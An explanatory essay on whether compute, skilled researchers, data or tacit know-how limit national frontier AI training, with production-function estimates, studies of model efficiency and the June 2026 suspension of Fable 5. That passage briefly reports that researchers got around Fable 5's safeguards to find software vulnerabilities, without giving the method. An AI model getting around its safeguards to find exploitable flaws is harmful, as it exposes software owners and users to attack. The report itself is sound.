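# Talent, data and research know-how as limits on national frontier AI training

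## What a frontier training run needs, and what it means for one input to be binding

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train such models. Many other governments want a developer of their own, and several are buying large computing clusters for that purpose. Experts disagree about whether chips are what these countries lack. Some argue that skilled people, training data and accumulated know-how are scarcer, while others argue that compute, the processing power available to a developer, determines who reaches the frontier.

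### The inputs

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers first until the function predicts text well, and then until it performs useful tasks.

The arithmetic runs on thousands of specialised chips working in parallel in a data centre. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single multiplications or additions. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments rather than the final training run. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as the American company Anthropic.

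Data for the first stage of training is mostly text from the web, along with code, books and scientific papers. It is measured in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Later stages need scarcer material, such as expert solutions and practice tasks with answers that a computer can check.

People bring know-how, some of which is in published papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which engineers learn through practice and from one another, and which documents do not fully convey. One example is a sense of whether an odd bump in a training curve will pass or ruin the run.

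Organisation is harder to count. Someone has to decide which ideas get chips and when to drop one, and the people preparing the data need to know what the people designing the model have found. The argument for treating organisation as a separate input is that some companies had plenty of everything else and still lagged behind. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a June 2026 essay written with a colleague, Grimm gives the example of Meta, which was due to spend $125 billion on chips that year, offered researchers salaries of over $100 million, and was still failing to catch up.

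### From raw text to a finished model

Engineers start by collecting trillions of words from copies of the web. They strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates and discard pages that a filter scores as poor. Then they decide how much code and mathematics to include, and which languages. They fill some of the gaps with synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten.

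A frontier training run lasts for months, so a team can't try ten versions of it and instead tests its choices on small models. In an ablation, the team changes one thing, such as the data filter or the share of code in the training data, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the results. It repeats promising changes at several model sizes, because an improvement in a small model can disappear in a large one.

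Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, comes next. The model processes a batch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm measures the prediction error, or loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. This cycle repeats many thousands of times over weeks or months. Chips fail during the run. Sometimes the loss jumps without warning, and the engineers on duty must decide whether to wait out this loss spike or restart from a saved copy of the model.

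A pretrained model can continue a text but does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. The model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can shorten this stage by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. But Epoch AI expects that a developer who wants broad reasoning ability will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning.

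*EU AI* (Stasenko and Langlais, 2026) describes training as a continuous process that has replaced a sequence of separate stages. Existing models curate the data, build the practice tasks and check the answers for the next model. Anastasia Stasenko and Pierre-Carl Langlais help run Pleias, a small French AI developer. If they are right, a team that has never trained a model lacks some of the tools for training one, as well as the experience.

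### Counting the arithmetic

A short formula estimates the compute that pretraining takes:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the chips multiply each parameter by some value and add the product to a running sum. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, because the chips must trace the error back through the intermediate values as well as to the parameters themselves. Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only this active fraction counts towards N. The formula ignores some smaller computations, and it leaves out post-training and every test run.

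Trinity Large, a model from the small American company Arcee AI, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. Its estimated training compute is C = 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That was already well short of the frontier in 2024. Epoch AI gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released that year. It estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's response to o1.

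Developers publish no figures for the leading models of late 2026, so any number is an extrapolation. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Two years of such growth from o1 would give between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP at constant computing prices, but those prices have fallen, so the range is too low. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, are already near 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A reasonable working figure for the largest runs of late 2026 is 10^27 FLOP, about 750 times the compute in the worked example, though it could be several times too high or too low.

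Suppose a country owns 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and its engineers run them at 40% of that peak.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, estimate by Epoch AI | 4 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| OpenAI o1, rough guess by Epoch AI | 4 × 10^25 | 4 months |
| Largest runs of late 2026, extrapolation | about 10^27 | 8 years |

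### When an input binds

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, while more of the others would add little. In the extreme case, where inputs must be used in fixed proportions, more of the others would add nothing. If every 10,000 chips needed 50 experienced engineers, for example, a country with 100,000 chips and 50 engineers could use only a tenth of its chips until it had more engineers.

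The inputs to a training run can partly replace one another. Suppose a team with 10,000 chips gets only 20% of their peak speed because of crashes and clumsy software, where an experienced team would get 40%. The government could double the team's computing speed by buying another 10,000 chips for $300 million, at perhaps $30,000 each, or by hiring 50 people who know how to fix the problem for $50 million a year, at a million dollars each. Know-how is the binding input here, because adding it is far cheaper than adding chips. But hiring would not double the speed a second time, since no team gets close to 100% of peak, so further increases would require more chips.

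Know-how also affects compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better data and algorithms can raise it several times over. The limit on this effect is less obvious, but a richer rival can often adopt the same improvements, which leaves the gap between the two unchanged.

It follows that nobody can name the binding constraint without first naming the goal.

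Some governments just want a large model of their own, perhaps for their language or their public services. The final training run then takes days or weeks on a cluster that a mid-sized country can afford. Stasenko and Langlais count public compute as the only component Europe has already secured, through EuroHPC, the European Union's network of supercomputers. But *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described that network as not adapted to AI modelling. Whichever view is right, countries at this level are more likely to be short of people who can use the chips to build a working model than of the chips themselves.

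A more ambitious goal is a model with a short capability lag, one that trails the best models of its time by some months. Followers have the advantage of knowing what can be done, and they can read what others have published and train on the leaders' outputs. According to Epoch AI, several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. A lagging model can still perform much worse on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished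 it in six or seven. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, so ordinary users would see a different gap.

Reaching the frontier takes roughly 10^27 FLOP for the final training run, plus more compute for the experiments before it, and the total is larger the following year. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states starting with little or no capability cannot train at the leaders' pace, and they note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. If a country's chips would need eight years for a training run, no plausible gain in utilisation would cut that to three months. Compute is a binding constraint for nearly every country with this goal. It is harder to say whether it is the only one, because Meta had enough chips and still fell behind the leaders.

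How much the choice of goal matters depends on the value of a second-best model. Grimm thinks such a model is worth very little commercially, because a small edge in performance brings enormous payoffs, and the French developer Mistral earned less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. But a government that fears losing access to foreign models may value a weaker one that nobody else can switch off.

### Who blames what

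Stasenko and Langlais call knowledge the actual bottleneck, because know-how decays once a developer stops training models and compute cannot restore it. They know the work first-hand, but they also have a stake in where public money goes. In a separate essay, *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Stasenko gives hardware more weight. She argues that a dependency remains even after a country buys its own chips, but she asks for both public compute and open data because she thinks neither is much use alone.

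Epoch AI takes the opposite view for the frontier, where it considers compute "the biggest factor" and thinks greater efficiency probably cannot make up for having ten times less of it. By its own account, the essay relies on limited evidence.

Bruegel appears to agree. A 2026 blog post, *The Humiliating Lie Behind Europe’s Technological Decline*, credits a recent Bruegel analysis with the view that Europe lacks compute and capital but not brains or ideas. That analysis, by Alicia García-Herrero and Bertin Martens, is titled "Europe needs a strategy to close the artificial intelligence compute gap" and is listed among the related research for Bruegel's *The battle for the AI stack*. The title supports the point about compute, but the point about brains is the blogger's paraphrase.

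Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, instead name a lack of European capital as the chief cause of Europe's lag. Capital is hard to place in a comparison of chips and people, because it buys both. More than 100 experts consulted by the EU's AI Office gave a similar diagnosis. According to the European Commission's summary, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), they think Europe trains a significant share of the world's AI talent but lacks computing infrastructure and growth capital on the scale that frontier AI requires. They ranked compute and energy as the most urgent priorities for the next two years, and listed attracting and keeping talent among the other problems to address.

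### The suspension of June 2026

Much of this argument dates from the summer of 2026, when European users suddenly lost access to the best available models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) set out these terms the same day. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models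 stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for approved organisations. Washington had also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

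The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it made an industrial policy question a security question, and people drew opposite lessons from it. Stasenko and Langlais published their case for know-how two days after the order. Grimm compared the dependence to Europe's long reliance on American software and argued that heavy European use of American models makes future restrictions less likely, because the sellers would lose customers. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) drew a lesson about hardware, citing a projection that in 2031 Europe will hold around 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States around 70%. Both plan to expand about fifteenfold, so the ratio between them would barely change. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year …* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September a coalition including the economist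 Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager set a target of 15% by 2030.

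## Theory: can skilled researchers make up for missing compute?

Whether good people can compensate for a shortage of chips depends on how easily one can replace the other in research. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, meaning the rate at which a developer finds better ways to train models. K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho), which can't exceed 1, determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

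σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output, whatever the value of σ.

Suppose a = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. A government then increases its compute tenfold without hiring more researchers. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and Y = (0.5 × 10^0.5 + 0.5 × 1)^2, or about 4.3. If σ = 1, then ρ = 0 and 1/ρ is undefined, but the formula's limit as ρ approaches 0 is K^a × L^(1 − a), which gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportion, so output stays at 1.

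| σ | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If compute and researchers must be used in fixed proportions, a state that buys only chips gains nothing until it hires. At σ = 0.5, its first purchase of chips raises output somewhat, but a second adds almost nothing. At σ = 1, buying chips alone keeps raising output but is expensive, since a tenfold increase takes 100 times the compute, or ten times the compute and ten times the staff. At σ = 2, the same increase takes about 28 times the compute, which a rich country short of researchers might accept.

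For ordinary capital and labour in the United States, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 to 0.7. In the example, those values would cap the gain from unlimited compute at between two and five times. The gain from adding researchers to a fixed amount of compute is also capped. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83, even unlimited research labour would speed up progress only about 30 times, a limit few governments will ever approach.

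All these figures are for a country that starts with compute and researchers in balance. If a country instead has only a tenth of the compute its researchers could use (L = 1, K = 0.1), then at σ = 0.5 buying the missing chips multiplies its output by 5.5. The same tenfold increase in compute multiplies the balanced country's output by only 1.8. A government therefore can't decide what to buy from the elasticity alone.

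### Estimates from four companies

Two economists, Whitfill and Wu (2025), made the main attempt to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They asked whether AI systems that do research would run short of chips, but σ also affects what additional human researchers could achieve.

Research output is hard to observe, so the study used data on what companies bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should have shifted heavily towards compute. The data consist of 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Some wages come from financial statements and others from job advertisements and salary websites. The only source for research compute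 was a press report about OpenAI in 2024, from which the study assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

They fitted the formula in two ways. In the first, K is the amount of research compute, and σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use six times as much compute per researcher. In the second, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers are needed in fixed proportions.

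The two results conflict because a unit of compute got cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive. When the unit price fell, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if it were replacing people. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

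Neither number deserves much weight. The second version assumes that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, so when the regression holds training compute constant, only headcount can vary. The estimate near zero therefore reflects how little headcount changed with relative prices and gives no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed over time. The first version is fragile too. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently moves the estimate from above 1 to 0.89.

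Applying a σ above 1 to a newcomer raises another problem. With σ = 2, the formula gives positive output even when L is zero, so ten units of compute and no researchers would produce 2.5 times as much research as the original balanced team. That is absurd unless AI systems do the work. All four companies already had research teams, so their purchases are weak evidence about a country starting without one.

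Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and offers none to replace them. It suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) also argues that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. An October 2026 model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

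Cost shares are a cruder guide. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in output from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, a leading company gains about half as much from 1% more researchers as from 1% more of everything else it pays for, which is mostly compute. But this holds only for small changes to a leading company's present mix of inputs, and a country with idle chips has a very different mix.

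### Why research uses so much compute

Researchers can't work out on paper whether a new training method will succeed, so they have to run ablations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much this costs at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

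| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on test runs of various sizes, synthetic data, other research, and unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Olmo 3, a family of open American models. The final-run figures are estimates, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid per hour. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and without it the company's share falls to about 12%.

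On a national cluster of 10,000 chips, a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take 12 days. If that run used 12.3% of the project's total compute, as at Zhipu AI, the whole project would take about 14 weeks. The final run for a model the size of OpenAI's o1 would take four months, and the whole project would take three and a half years if the final run had the same share of compute as at OpenAI.

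Denain and Wu found weak evidence at best that followers need fewer experiments, as would be expected if they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Zhipu AI spent nearly the same proportion on work other than final runs as OpenAI, a much larger company. Epoch AI sees the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI as a sign that copying does not remove the cost of experiments.

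Skill affects how large the experiments must be. If a team can predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size, it can run a thousand useful tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu include this advantage in their formula as a constant multiplier, x, but an experienced team probably has a higher x than a new one because it knows which results from small tests to trust.

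Such a team can infer only so much, however. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says that a central dispute about how fast research can go without more compute is whether improvements in small models carry over to large ones. Some improvements grow with scale. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over older designs increases with training compute. A team confined to small experiments would have underrated it.

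Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. If a country aiming at the frontier keeps its cluster the same size, then each year it can run only a quarter or a fifth as many frontier-sized experiments as the year before. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, more researchers can't make up the loss. But a country that wants a modest model in its own language can run its tests at that model's size, where skilled people can replace a good deal of compute.

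### Skill that documents leave out

The production function measures L by counting researchers, which assumes that a government can buy L the way it buys K. Sociologists of science have long doubted this because research depends on tacit knowledge. The classic study is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), about a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970.

The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built one could put together the simplest version in a few days. Eighteen months after the announcement, Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visits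 and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or after someone had spent time working there. Two attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built one failed.

Collins explained one cause of failure in a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current). Builders who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, but those with only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

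Often the teachers didn't know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one group of learners couldn't manage. An American laboratory built a working laser using pieces of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

Scientists in competing laboratories also withheld some knowledge deliberately. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more, and one told Collins that published articles prove that the writers have done something without enabling anyone else to do it. The case therefore involves both knowledge that nobody could write down and knowledge that people chose to keep back. A government could in principle obtain the second kind by hiring one willing insider. Collins also conceded that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

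MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the argument to nuclear weapons design, where governments had spent decades putting expertise into computer programs. American designers told them that the programs still required human judgement. According to the version reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, a newcomer with the right scientific background took five years to become useful, and the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write a textbook of the craft but could not.

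The history of the atomic bomb gives the theory some support. Even with a detailed stolen description of the first American design, the Soviet Union needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain needed five, although some of its scientists had worked on that project. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce the materials, and nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Some designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because they wanted to prevent a ban on testing. MacKenzie also notes that foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest form of the theory.

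Mackenzie and Spinardi's conclusion about the loss of skill is the more relevant one for a national AI programme. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* argued that such skill disappears if the people who have it die or retire without training successors, and that later generations would have to recreate it. Stasenko and Langlais make a similar claim about European model developers, on a much shorter timescale.

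### What code and weights can carry

Unlike a laser, a trained model can be reproduced exactly by copying the file. A country that downloads an open-weight model has a working model even if nobody there could have trained it. Published training code also records more than a circuit diagram does. It includes every setting in the program, even those its developers thought unimportant, so a team that reuses it is much less likely to miss a detail like the length of the laser's wire.

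AI developers have also copied one another faster than the laser builders did. According to Epoch AI, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Other reasoning models similarly followed soon after o1. Neither case proves that documents are enough, though. The copiers already knew how to train models, and AI researchers gossip and change employers, the channels that Collins found to matter.

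Code and weights also leave out the failed experiments behind the developer's choices, and a training recipe that works on one cluster may fail with different chips, other data or a larger model. Tacit knowledge therefore probably matters less for running or adapting a published model than for training a better one, where the team has to decide what to change.

Researchers develop that kind of judgement through practice, which in AI means running experiments on chips. The formula treats K and L as separate purchases, but the compute a team uses for experiments this year makes its researchers more productive the next. A government that buys chips for inexperienced staff may therefore get more from them over several years than the one-off calculation implies, provided the staff can run many experiments and keep their jobs afterwards. If it reserves the cluster for a single large run, it gets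 a model, but its staff miss most of that practice.

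## Statistical comparisons of hundreds of models

Estimates of how far researchers can replace compute are based on the purchases of four companies. Far more data exist on finished models, because many developers publish parameter and token counts and anyone can test a model they have downloaded. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used such data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of compute from the effect of the developer.

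Their measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, with scores corrected for guessing. They calculated training compute as 6ND and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

y is a model's score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 at 50% and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further points are harder to gain. C is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. All models released in the same period share a value of δ, which captures methods that spread across the field. The developer effect, ν, is the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten major developers each have their own value of ν, and the rest share three values, grouped by the average size of their models. ε is the variation specific to each model that the other terms don't explain.

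The estimate of β is 0.79. Suppose a developer scores 50%, and a rival has equally good methods but a tenth of the compute. The rival's log-odds are then −0.79, which is a score of about 31%. If the rival instead used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the developer, its log-odds would rise by 0.79 × log₁₀(2.3), or 0.29, and it would score about 38%. It would need to be ten times as efficient to match the developer's score.

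The rival also benefits from progress shared across developers. Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), this progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. With the later methods, the rival would score 48%, almost what the larger developer scored about a year and a half earlier. But the larger developer would score 67% with the same methods, even without buying more chips.

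The slope is uncertain and depends on which models are included. For the 61 larger models from major developers, β is only 0.47, so training with a tenth of the compute lowers a score of 50% to 39% rather than 31%.

### How much each factor explains

Mertens and colleagues divided the credit using a Shapley decomposition, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For example, compute alone might explain 40% of the variation in scores, the developer alone 20%, and the two together 50%. Compute then adds 40 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, so its share is the average, 35 points, and the developer's is the remaining 15.

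Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. The study's summary gives a range of 14–18% for developers, but their share reaches 34% in some subsamples. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Specialised models account for some of that spread, since a model tuned for one kind of task may do badly on a general exam. Still, a company's know-how evidently doesn't guarantee that its next model will be efficient.

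These shares don't show what a government should buy. Compute explains a lot partly because it varies so much between models. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If every developer had the same number of chips, compute would explain none of the variation, even though no one could train a model without chips.

### The frontier result

The study's most striking claim is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing the top scorers of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B with 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues break down the change in log-odds as follows:

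| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute, up about 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

On these figures, the growth in compute more than accounts for the improvement, but both ends of the comparison are doubtful. Llama 2 70B was not the best model of its time, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI rates GPT-4 well above Llama 2 70B and estimates that GPT-4 took 26 times as much compute to train.

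The compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, relies on an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model, and about four times a reasonable guess for the largest runs of late 2026. Compute grows only 24-fold from GPT-4 to a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, which is worth 1.1 in log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still contribute more than shared progress, but by a much smaller margin.

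Mertens and colleagues knew that the outside estimates were weak, so they repeated the analysis without them and again found that compute was the largest source of frontier progress. But the top model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure has a different problem.

### Why DeepSeek looks inefficient

DeepSeek (2024) reports that V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when N counts only the active parameters, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Mertens and colleagues list 10^25.8, or about 6 × 10^25, without explaining the number. The formula gives that value when N counts all 671 billion parameters, which overstates the training compute 18-fold.

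If this is an error, it changes the result. With active parameters and β still at 0.79, extra compute contributes 0.5 rather than 1.5 to the gain in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, which is less than the 0.7 from shared progress. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change β, so the proper figure requires a new regression.

The overcount may also explain why DeepSeek ranks last among the major developers. The study estimates that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft. Few people in the field would rank DeepSeek last, since it trained a model comparable to the leading American ones of 2024 on 2,048 chips. If every DeepSeek model in the sample had the same 18-fold overcount, correcting it would raise the company's factor to about 41. The real correction is probably smaller, because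 some of its older models use all their parameters for every token. The estimate is also imprecise, since the standard error gives a range of 0.6 to about 8 before any correction.

The ranking changes completely when the comparison covers only larger models. The factors below are calculated from the study's published coefficients, with DeepSeek set to 1.

| Developer | Efficiency, all 809 models | Efficiency, 61 larger models of major developers |
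|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 1.3 |

Microsoft's efficiency lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 27-fold to 1.3-fold, and Meta goes from twice as efficient as DeepSeek to one-seventh as efficient. Microsoft's high score in the full sample probably reflects its Phi models, which are small and were trained partly on text generated by larger models. A government could not use this table to decide which company's engineers to hire.

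### What a company effect contains

The developer effect combines things that a government would have to obtain separately. Skilled staff, better data, a strong teacher model, and training aimed at the kind of question in the exam all raise it. So do experiments, which use more compute than the final runs but are left out of the 6ND estimate of training compute. An efficient recipe may be the product of thousands of test runs, so part of the developer effect comes from compute.

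One of the study's examples shows how a small model can benefit from compute spent training a larger one. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left on roughly 100 billion tokens. The figure for Minitron 4B includes the retraining but not the compute used to train the larger model.

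Other features of the data could make skill look less important than it is. The 687 models from outside the ten major developers share three developer effects. If one of their developers has both better engineers and more chips than its peers, the regression attributes some of the engineers' work to the chips. Many entries also share a base model instead of coming from separate pretraining runs. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. A small company that adapted Meta's Llama therefore appears with the compute that Meta used.

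For a country without an AI industry, the most serious gap is that the data include only released models. If a government bought a cluster and its team never produced a usable model, the data would not include that failure. The regression can therefore show the effect of more compute only for teams that already know how to train a model.

The study also predates most of today's methods. Its data end in March 2025, and it leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. Its compute figures rarely cover post-training, which has since grown in importance. When the researchers added the reasoning models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap in efficiency between models from the same developer widened from 41-fold to 186-fold.

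### How many months the followers trail

Leading developers no longer publish the figures needed for such a regression. Capability lag is easier to measure because it requires only test scores and release dates. Most estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. This roughly compares developers that have less compute with those that have more, since the strongest open-weight models mostly come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the American leaders.

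*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

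To average over such cycles, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 and found the latest date at which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. It had been about three months from 2023 to October 2025.

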